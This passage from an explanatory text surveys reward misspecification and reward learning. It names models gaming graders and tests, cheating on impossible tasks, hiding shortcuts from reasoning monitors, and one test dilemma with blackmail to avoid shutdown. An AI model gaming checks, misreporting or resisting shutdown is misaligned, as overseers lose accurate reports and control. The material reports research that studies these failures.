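Pan and colleagues tested premise 3 in 2022. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated settings: highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the networks by the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on it. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

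In one traffic case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward included average commuting time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic and slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the many cars already on the highway moving fast and raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp were stuck and the average commute became longer. An engineer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behavior.

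The count of five depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks better protected the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted the case as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, and the larger networks used more insulin. More capability helped in one Riverraid case, where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

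Later studies of language models that write code found different effects of capability on reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tests that contradicted their written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a program's pass rates on tests the model could see and on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though not zero. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it cannot build a working program.

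Training, as well as capability, affects how often models exploit flaws in their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that 13 models did so between 0% and 13.9% of the time. Of two models built on the same base model, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases and the other in 0.6%, although their training also differed in other ways. Models with rates near zero had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. Premise 3 therefore describes a real tendency, which training can strengthen or weaken.

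### What a designer would have to communicate

Designers can usually patch a flaw once they have seen it, so the argument also needs premise 4, that there are too many flaws to find in advance. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this premise. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. They suggest that the possible interactions between parts of a program multiply much faster than the tests of individual features. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

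Marklund and colleagues turn the premise into a theorem. In their model, a designer gives every possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. An outcome is an entire history, such as all the requests and logs that a company's software will ever produce. The agent receives a proxy reward fixed before it learned about its environment. It then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

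Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about what the designer wants. One of them also knows nothing about the environment. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The other knows the environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary reward with great skill, so it may make the world uninhabitable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the expected true rewards of these two agents, and they attribute such results to the agent's competence.

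A program that runs an electricity grid illustrates how a fixed reward can fail. It earns its proxy reward by having few outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The program loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

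For the agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. On the right, V† is the safety threshold. The baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2, is the average true reward from skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The divergence, d_KL, measures how far the threshold lies above this baseline and grows as good outcomes become harder to reach by luck. The *attainability* of an outcome, p_att(o), is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.

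Attainability matters because the designer must specify the desired outcomes before knowing which ones will be attainable. Suppose the building manager describes one perfect day of deliveries in complete detail. If the lift is out of order that day, that history is impossible, so the robot needs a second choice, then a third. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the robot would have to go through about a million acceptable outcomes, on average, to find one it can bring about.

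The proof of a simple case sorts all outcomes at random into L groups, and the environment will make only one group attainable. The designer does not know which, so the proxy has to identify a good outcome in every group. That takes L times as much information as a single group would. Each outcome has a 1/L chance of being attainable, which gives the first factor in the formula.

### From under a byte to 290 gigabytes

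To see what the bound implies, take a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01. The divergence is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing by the attainability gives the minimum information:

| Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | Less than a byte |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | About 290 kilobytes |
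| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | About 290 gigabytes |

A company could easily supply 290 kilobytes of information about its own preferences, roughly the plain text of a short novel, but it could hardly supply 290 gigabytes. Nobody has measured the attainability or the baseline for any real task, so we cannot use the theorem to tell which case applies.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be enormous. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, with the threshold still at 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A baseline that small is conceivable because almost every possible terabyte of logs is gibberish, but a designer can reject gibberish with a short rule instead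 of checking each file.

The theorem leaves out such rules because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences have more structure. If the manager dislikes a visitor being startled on Monday, the robot can guess how the manager would feel about it happening on Tuesday.

A second version of the theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the chance of reaching any outcome in a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may change little, because if similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

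The bound depends on how broad the clusters are. Suppose every history in which the parcels arrive and nobody gets hurt has the same high reward. A capable robot could reach one of these histories in almost any building, so the attainability would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to 2.3 bits. If the reward depends on details that vary from one building to the next, the clusters are narrow and the bound is high. A low bound would not prove that a short reward function is safe, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

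Both versions also assume that the true reward does not depend on which outcomes are attainable. This is doubtful, because people take into account what is possible when they form many of their wishes.

### Learned rewards and weaker agents

The bound applies to learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. Each choice supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits require at least 2.3 million choices. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and in practice agents have over-optimized reward models fitted to human choices. Learning a reward from choices may make the necessary information easier to supply, but that information is still required.

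Changing the reward later might help. The multiplier in the formula is large because the designer has to cover environments the agent will never meet. If the designer can answer questions after the lift has broken down, they need to judge only the options that remain. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from feedback as it works. They do not settle when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

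The same paper also proves that a weaker agent can do better with this kind of proxy. The agent is penalized for moving away from policies that someone could have chosen without any information, rather than being left to maximize the proxy freely. The paper calls the result "Goldilocks' Law". If the designer supplies any information at all, some proxy and some strength of penalty will lead to a better result than having no information, provided that those starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

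The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the true reward with random noise. Optimizing this proxy a little helps on average, even though optimizing it as hard as possible may be disastrous. A real proxy may have systematic errors instead, and the theorem does not specify how much to optimize. Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its original version or by stopping training early. However, a restricted agent may also miss the best actions available to it.

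### Tasks with an exact check

The argument fails when designers can write down the true reward, as they can in Go with one line that rewards winning. Go is chaotic in three senses: it has far too many positions to list, a single stone can decide the result, and the opponent reacts to every move. The short reward still works because the rules define winning in every position and do not change during play.

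Machine-checked proofs are similar. A mathematician writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, and the reward is 1 if the checker accepts a proof of it and 0 otherwise. Finding a proof may be extremely difficult, but the designer of the reward does not have to anticipate any of the steps. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, the one useful case their theorem allows. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, all valid proofs of the statement belong to a single cluster, so the designer does not have to describe them separately.

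Ordinary programming tasks are less closed. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of their tasks involving real software projects with many files, but on only 2.9% of self-contained coding problems. The comparison is imperfect because the model had more tools in the larger projects, and because both sets contained a deliberately wrong test, so neither had an exact check.

Even an exact check covers only what the designer asked for. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the statement expresses the original question.

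## Hand-built tasks and graders in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually write a separate grader for each task instead of one reward function for all the model's work. A grader for booking a meeting only has to check whether the model booked that meeting correctly, so developers don't have to define good office work in general. They hope that a model trained on thousands of such tasks will also do well on tasks they never wrote.

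### From a simulated office to an updated model

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks and published their findings in 2026 in a newsletter of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They describe three parts of the setup. The *environment* is a simulated workplace that includes the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or software those actions affect. A *task* is an instruction for the model to carry out there. A *grader* scores the attempt.

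One environment might be a copy of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another might be a copy of Excel, where the model has to build a table of revenue by region. The grader then compares the table with a reference solution. For a programming task, the environment is often a real software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests.

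The model attempts the same task many times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the words of the passing attempts and less likely to produce those of the failing attempts. Every word in a passing attempt gets the same credit, so if the attempt includes a dishonest step, that step becomes more likely too.

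If every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers might drop the task for harder ones.

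### A grader for booking a meeting

Turing, a company that sells training environments, built a simulated calendar service called Calendar Gym. An agent can use more than 25 operations in it, such as listing calendars, creating events and changing who has access. Each run has its own database, so a grader can check the outcome with a query.

Suppose the instruction is to book half an hour on Thursday for Alice, Bob and Carol at a time when all three are free. A plausible grader gives 1 point if the database meets four conditions at the end, and 0 otherwise:

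1. There is exactly one new event on Thursday.
2. It lasts 30 minutes.
3. Alice, Bob and Carol are all on the guest list.
4. It does not overlap with any other event in their calendars.

An agent can pass by deleting Bob's appointment with a client and booking the meeting in its place. The grader's author can prevent this by adding a fifth condition, that all the original events are still there. The agent can still book the meeting for three in the morning, when everyone is free. A condition about working hours would prevent that, but the author has to foresee such a booking or see an agent make one.

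Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) includes a grader that misses some errors. The task is to let Alice edit Bob's project calendar. The grader's query counts the entries that give her this right, and the agent passes if the count is one. The query does not check Bob's other calendars, so an agent that is unsure which calendar the instruction means could give Alice access to all of them and pass. An agent would also pass if it made her an owner of the project calendar, which is more access than she needs.

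The same article has sample code for rewarding each step. An operation that works earns 1 point, plus 0.2 during the first few steps, and creating a new event subtracts 0.1. An agent that looks at three calendars and then books the meeting would collect 4.7 points. An agent that lists the calendars 20 times would collect 20.8, if the run lasts that long. The same flaw made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go round in circles. Turing offers the code as an illustration, and a developer could avoid the problem by rewarding only the final state of the database.

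Turing also tested how much the wording of an instruction matters. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction to share Bob's project calendar included the calendar's exact identifier, and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in plain language. Some agents took the first calendar that seemed to match, and others made up an identifier.

These are a seller's own figures for one scenario. The desired result was the same under both wordings, so the difference reflects the agents' trouble interpreting the instruction. A better reward function would not have helped them identify the calendar. But a developer who writes every training task with exact identifiers will see high scores without training the model to handle requests as people normally phrase them.

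### What developers buy and what goes wrong

Some AI companies build their own environments, and others buy them from specialized startups or from firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Barber and Denain collected these rough prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
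| One unusually complex programming task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |

Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive use costs about four or five times as much. One copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution, or look through the project's history for later changes that already contain the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Sellers have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but researchers at companies that train models made the same complaint. Models had become less likely to exploit such flaws over the previous year, but the problem was no less of a priority.

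Another major worry was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors were not just having a language model write the tasks. Another complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

Faults in the software around a grader can also distort training. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint by writing code. When the software that displayed the pictures timed out or the scoring program was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, as if the painting were bad. The developer, Sergio Paniego, fixed this by excluding those attempts from the comparison.

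In another of the Foundation's examples, a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The grader's structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the pelican. Adding a second model to judge the picture did not help, because its scores gave the first model too little to learn from.

### A few costly tasks or many cheap ones

A developer with a fixed budget can commission a few carefully built tasks or generate many cheap ones with a program. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for the carefully built ones in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They wrote it for Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks.

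Their argument starts from the cost of computing. They expected an attempt at a typical task to run soon to about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, the cost is

$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480$$

A company that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400 on computing. Erdil and colleagues argue that paying only $100 for the task would be a false economy, since a poor task wastes the computing. They predicted that within about a year, AI companies would be spending a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range mostly below this.

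The price per token is what a customer pays, so a company's own cost may be lower. If that cost were a third of the price, the total would be $800. Erdil and colleagues argue that the price is still the right measure, because the company could have sold the same computing to customers.

A larger gap in the argument is the lack of any comparison between what models learn from expensive and cheap tasks. High computing costs are a good reason to avoid broken tasks, but they are not evidence that one $2,000 task teaches a model more than twenty sound $100 tasks. Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap generated tasks are less varied and give weaker feedback, but they report no experiment to test this.

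Even a good task gives sparse feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt, that feedback contains at most one bit of information. Each attempt therefore takes a lot of computation for how little it teaches the model, whichever kind of task the developer buys.

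### Checklists as rewards

Simple programs cannot grade the output of many tasks, such as answering medical questions, where an answer must be accurate, complete and clear. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria often written for a single question. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

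Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning the judge's decisions into a reward:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A criterion's weight w is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 otherwise. For a patient's question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining why the pain may be serious, and −2 for stating a diagnosis as certain. An answer that only advises emergency care earns 5 points for that and 2 for not stating a diagnosis as certain, out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.7.

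Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics like this. In some runs a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward, and in others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models checked the judges' decisions but played no part in training. The researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check, and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected:

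| Judge during training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of the weak judge's decisions on medical answers were wrong in the model's favour. The error rate is much higher among newly credited criteria because training reinforces any answer that gains credit, even by mistake. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

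The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, such as naming one warning sign when the rubric required two. In the second, it counted a point that the answer never stated. In the third, it gave credit for a statement on the right topic that was not the specific claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but in nearly the same proportions.

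The panel is a better judge, but it can still be wrong. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The trained model was also small, although models two and four times its size showed the same rise on medical questions.

A better judge does not correct a poor rubric. Even with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred those from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. None of the rubrics in the training data had negative weights, so a model can raise its score by adding claims and may lose nothing for false ones.

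*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two results may be compatible, since random grading mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, while mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do not.

Rubrics can also make up for weaknesses in exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions. Using both worked better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalize false steps in mathematical reasoning, which a grader that checks only the final answer would miss.

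### What carries over to other tasks

Nobody can write a task for every situation, so the value of hand-built tasks depends on how much of the training carries over to other tasks. The evidence is mixed. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each and holding back a fifth of the prompts for checking. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Gains were modest on a different instruction-following test, which measures a closely related skill. The model did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction, and its largest gain was 4.5 percentage points, on instructions about punctuation.

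Anthropic found a case where training on narrow examples generalised poorly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, but the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

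When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it further. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, so a low test score was no longer a good predictor of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

A very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked better. About 3 million tokens of these examples matched the test results of about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audits.

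*Teaching Claude Why* is mostly about training data rather than reward functions, because in most of these experiments the model learned to imitate written examples. It supports the worry that fixing known cases may leave others unfixed, but it also shows that well-chosen training can improve a model's behavior in cases nobody wrote down. In an experiment with reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more varied background instructions to their training conversations, and the model improved faster on the dilemmas. They do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

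Cheating can also carry over to new kinds of exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of known exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, one model still exploited flaws in about 25% of cases, but the other did so in less than 5%. A model can therefore learn to find flaws without becoming equally inclined to use them.

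### How often current models cheat

Like Zhong and colleagues, Anthropic measures cheating with impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives these rates for two of the company's models:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 13.3% |
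| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every test and responded more to the instruction not to cheat. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more with that instruction than without it. These rates do not measure how often either model cheats in ordinary work, where it can usually succeed without cheating.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small text versions of grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In a world with a shortcut the designers did not want agents to take, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden measure. In a boat race, it stepped on and off one square to collect points instead of going round the track.

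Some of this may be confusion rather than reward hacking, because the prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards. The models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, though a reasoning model without the instruction scored 48.42. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the hidden score widened.

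The difficulty of the tasks may affect how much cheating a model learns. *We need to RL less*, a forum post, argues that training at the limit of a model's ability encourages reward hacking, and suggests using tasks that the model can solve about once in four tries. This might help because honest successes would make up more of the rewarded attempts. For example, if a model cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts, cheats make up a third of the rewarded attempts when it succeeds honestly in another 2%, but only about 4% when it succeeds honestly in another 25%. The post's advice conflicts with what Barber and Denain heard from developers, who want hard tasks.

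Penalizing cheating can backfire if the penalty applies to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. The run did not produce any model Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

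In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Penalizing the reasoning had therefore made the model mention its shortcuts less often without making it take fewer. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize a model's reasoning, since developers use that text to detect cheating.

### How far hand-built tasks have carried coding and mathematics

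Hand-built tasks have produced large gains despite these failures. Barber and Denain trace the current approach to o1, a model OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended the method to many more kinds of task. Mahmoud and colleagues, who found weaknesses in rubrics in their experiments, describe training on checkable answers as highly effective in mathematics and coding. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in AI capabilities to increased computing for reinforcement learning.

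Programming is the more informative of the two because its graders are often imperfect. Models sometimes exploit gaps in the tests, but training on these tests has made models much better at programming. Models can evidently learn a great deal from a proxy reward before its flaws dominate, especially if developers keep repairing it. Programming was also easier to start with, because many software projects already had tests written by their own engineers.

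How well the same method will work in other areas is less clear. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. Developers are now building more tasks from office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, where a grader can often check the final result. Even in programming, a grader that only runs tests gives the same score to every solution that passes, though one researcher pointed out that some may be better engineered than others.

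## How a reward function is learned from people's choices

An experienced programmer can often tell which of two programs that pass the same tests is better engineered, even if she couldn't write down the rule she used. To learn a reward function, engineers collect many choices like hers and look for a function that would explain them.

### A person picks from a set of options

People reveal what they want in many ways, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put a wide range of them into one framework. The *choice set* contains the options that the person could have picked. A *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function can score trajectories but not a push or a sentence. The framework then assumes that the person picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward):

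$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here c is the option picked, r is the reward function, and the sum runs over the whole choice set. β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 0 they pick at random, and with a very large β they always pick the best. In between, they make mistakes, mostly when two options are almost equally good. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for a person who settles for an option that is good enough. Among choice rules that fall short of the best by the same average amount, this one requires the fewest further assumptions.

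For the parcel robot, four kinds of behaviour become choices as follows:

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The run itself |
| Demonstrates a delivery | Every run the person could have demonstrated | The run itself |
| Pushes the robot aside | Every push the person could have given | The planned run, bent smoothly through the new position |
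| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or finishing the planned run |

Only the person comparing two runs sees a list of options, so for the other rows, the robot's engineers have to work out what else the person could have done. If the receptionist pushes the robot away from her desk as it passes, the robot infers that she prefers the resulting path to the paths that other pushes would have produced, so it can keep its distance the next day. If someone hits the off switch, the robot infers that standing still was probably better than what it was about to do.

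The framework also changes how a robot should read feedback that seems to need no interpretation. Experiments have found that people scold a robot when it does worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a scolding as a choice of the expected run over the actual one, rather than as a reward of −1. An instruction can similarly be read as a choice among the instructions a person could have given. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. Even a hand-written reward function can count as a choice among the functions the designer might have written.

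Learning a reward function from choices depends on correctly guessing which options the person knew they had. A visitor who demonstrates a delivery by the stairs may not know about the lift, and a robot that assumes they do would wrongly infer that people dislike lifts.

### The formula for two options

With two options, A and B, the rule becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)}+e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

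Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by the term for A gives the second. The formula is called the *Bradley-Terry model*, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula in another way. They assume that a person perceives the reward of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice is given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

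The predicted probability that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every option would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone cannot determine a unique reward function. Developers can resolve this ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference option.

To train a reward model, developers adjust its parameters, φ, to make the choices in their data as probable as possible. For a language model, this means minimizing the loss

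$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where x is the user's request, y_w is the answer the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The β has disappeared because the model can make its rewards larger or smaller to the same effect.

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology and a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. A person comparing the two answers prefers the apology. If the reward model scores the apology at 2 and the other answer at 1, it gives this choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by pushing the score of the chosen answer up and the score of the rejected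 answer down.

### What one choice of route reveals

A choice can also show how much a person cares about something. Suppose the parcel robot has two routes to the same desk. The fast one saves 5 minutes but has one near-miss with a pedestrian, and the slow one has none. The engineers don't know how bad the building manager thinks a near-miss is, so they consider two hypotheses, that it is as bad as 10 minutes of delay or as bad as 1 minute. They measure reward in minutes, give the slow route a reward of 0, and assume that β = 0.5.

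| | Near-miss costs 10 minutes | Near-miss costs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the fast route | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Reward of the slow route | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the manager picks the slow route | 92.4% | 11.9% |

Before asking, the engineers think the hypotheses are equally likely. The manager picks the slow route. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a near-miss costs 10 minutes is now

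$$\frac{0.5\times 0.924}{0.5\times 0.924+0.5\times 0.119}\approx 0.89$$

If the manager picks the slow route again, the probability rises to about 98%. If the manager then picks the fast route, it falls back to about 84%, because the model allows for mistakes and changes of mood.

The strength of these conclusions depends on β. If the engineers had assumed β = 0.05, the first choice would have raised the probability only to about 56%. If they had assumed that the manager never makes a mistake, that same choice would have ruled out the second hypothesis. Engineers who overestimate β therefore become too confident too quickly.

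Engineers can combine different kinds of evidence in the same way. If the manager compares two routes and later switches the robot off, and the two acts are independent given the reward function, the engineers multiply the probabilities of the two acts. When the reward function is a large neural network, they cannot track the probability of every possible function. They usually fit only the function that best explains the choices, or a few such functions, which gives them only a rough estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

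### A backflip from 900 choices

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly in small worlds or with features that they had chosen by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with neural networks in video games and simulated robots. Their system ran three processes at once:

1. The agent acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained it on the current reward model.
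2. The system sent pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, to a person, who picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The system refitted the reward model to all the choices so far, on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

The people were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They answered each question in three to five seconds, so each task took half an hour to five hours of human time. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

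The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human choices for each task, although they never saw the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices for each game, the agents improved substantially on most, but they failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human choices did better than a similar agent trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but people gave it credit for getting close.

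These tasks already had a reward function to check against. To test a goal without one, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They made 900 choices between clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, from measures such as backward roll and height. The hand-written reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. This is one comparison on one task, and the researchers judged the clips themselves.

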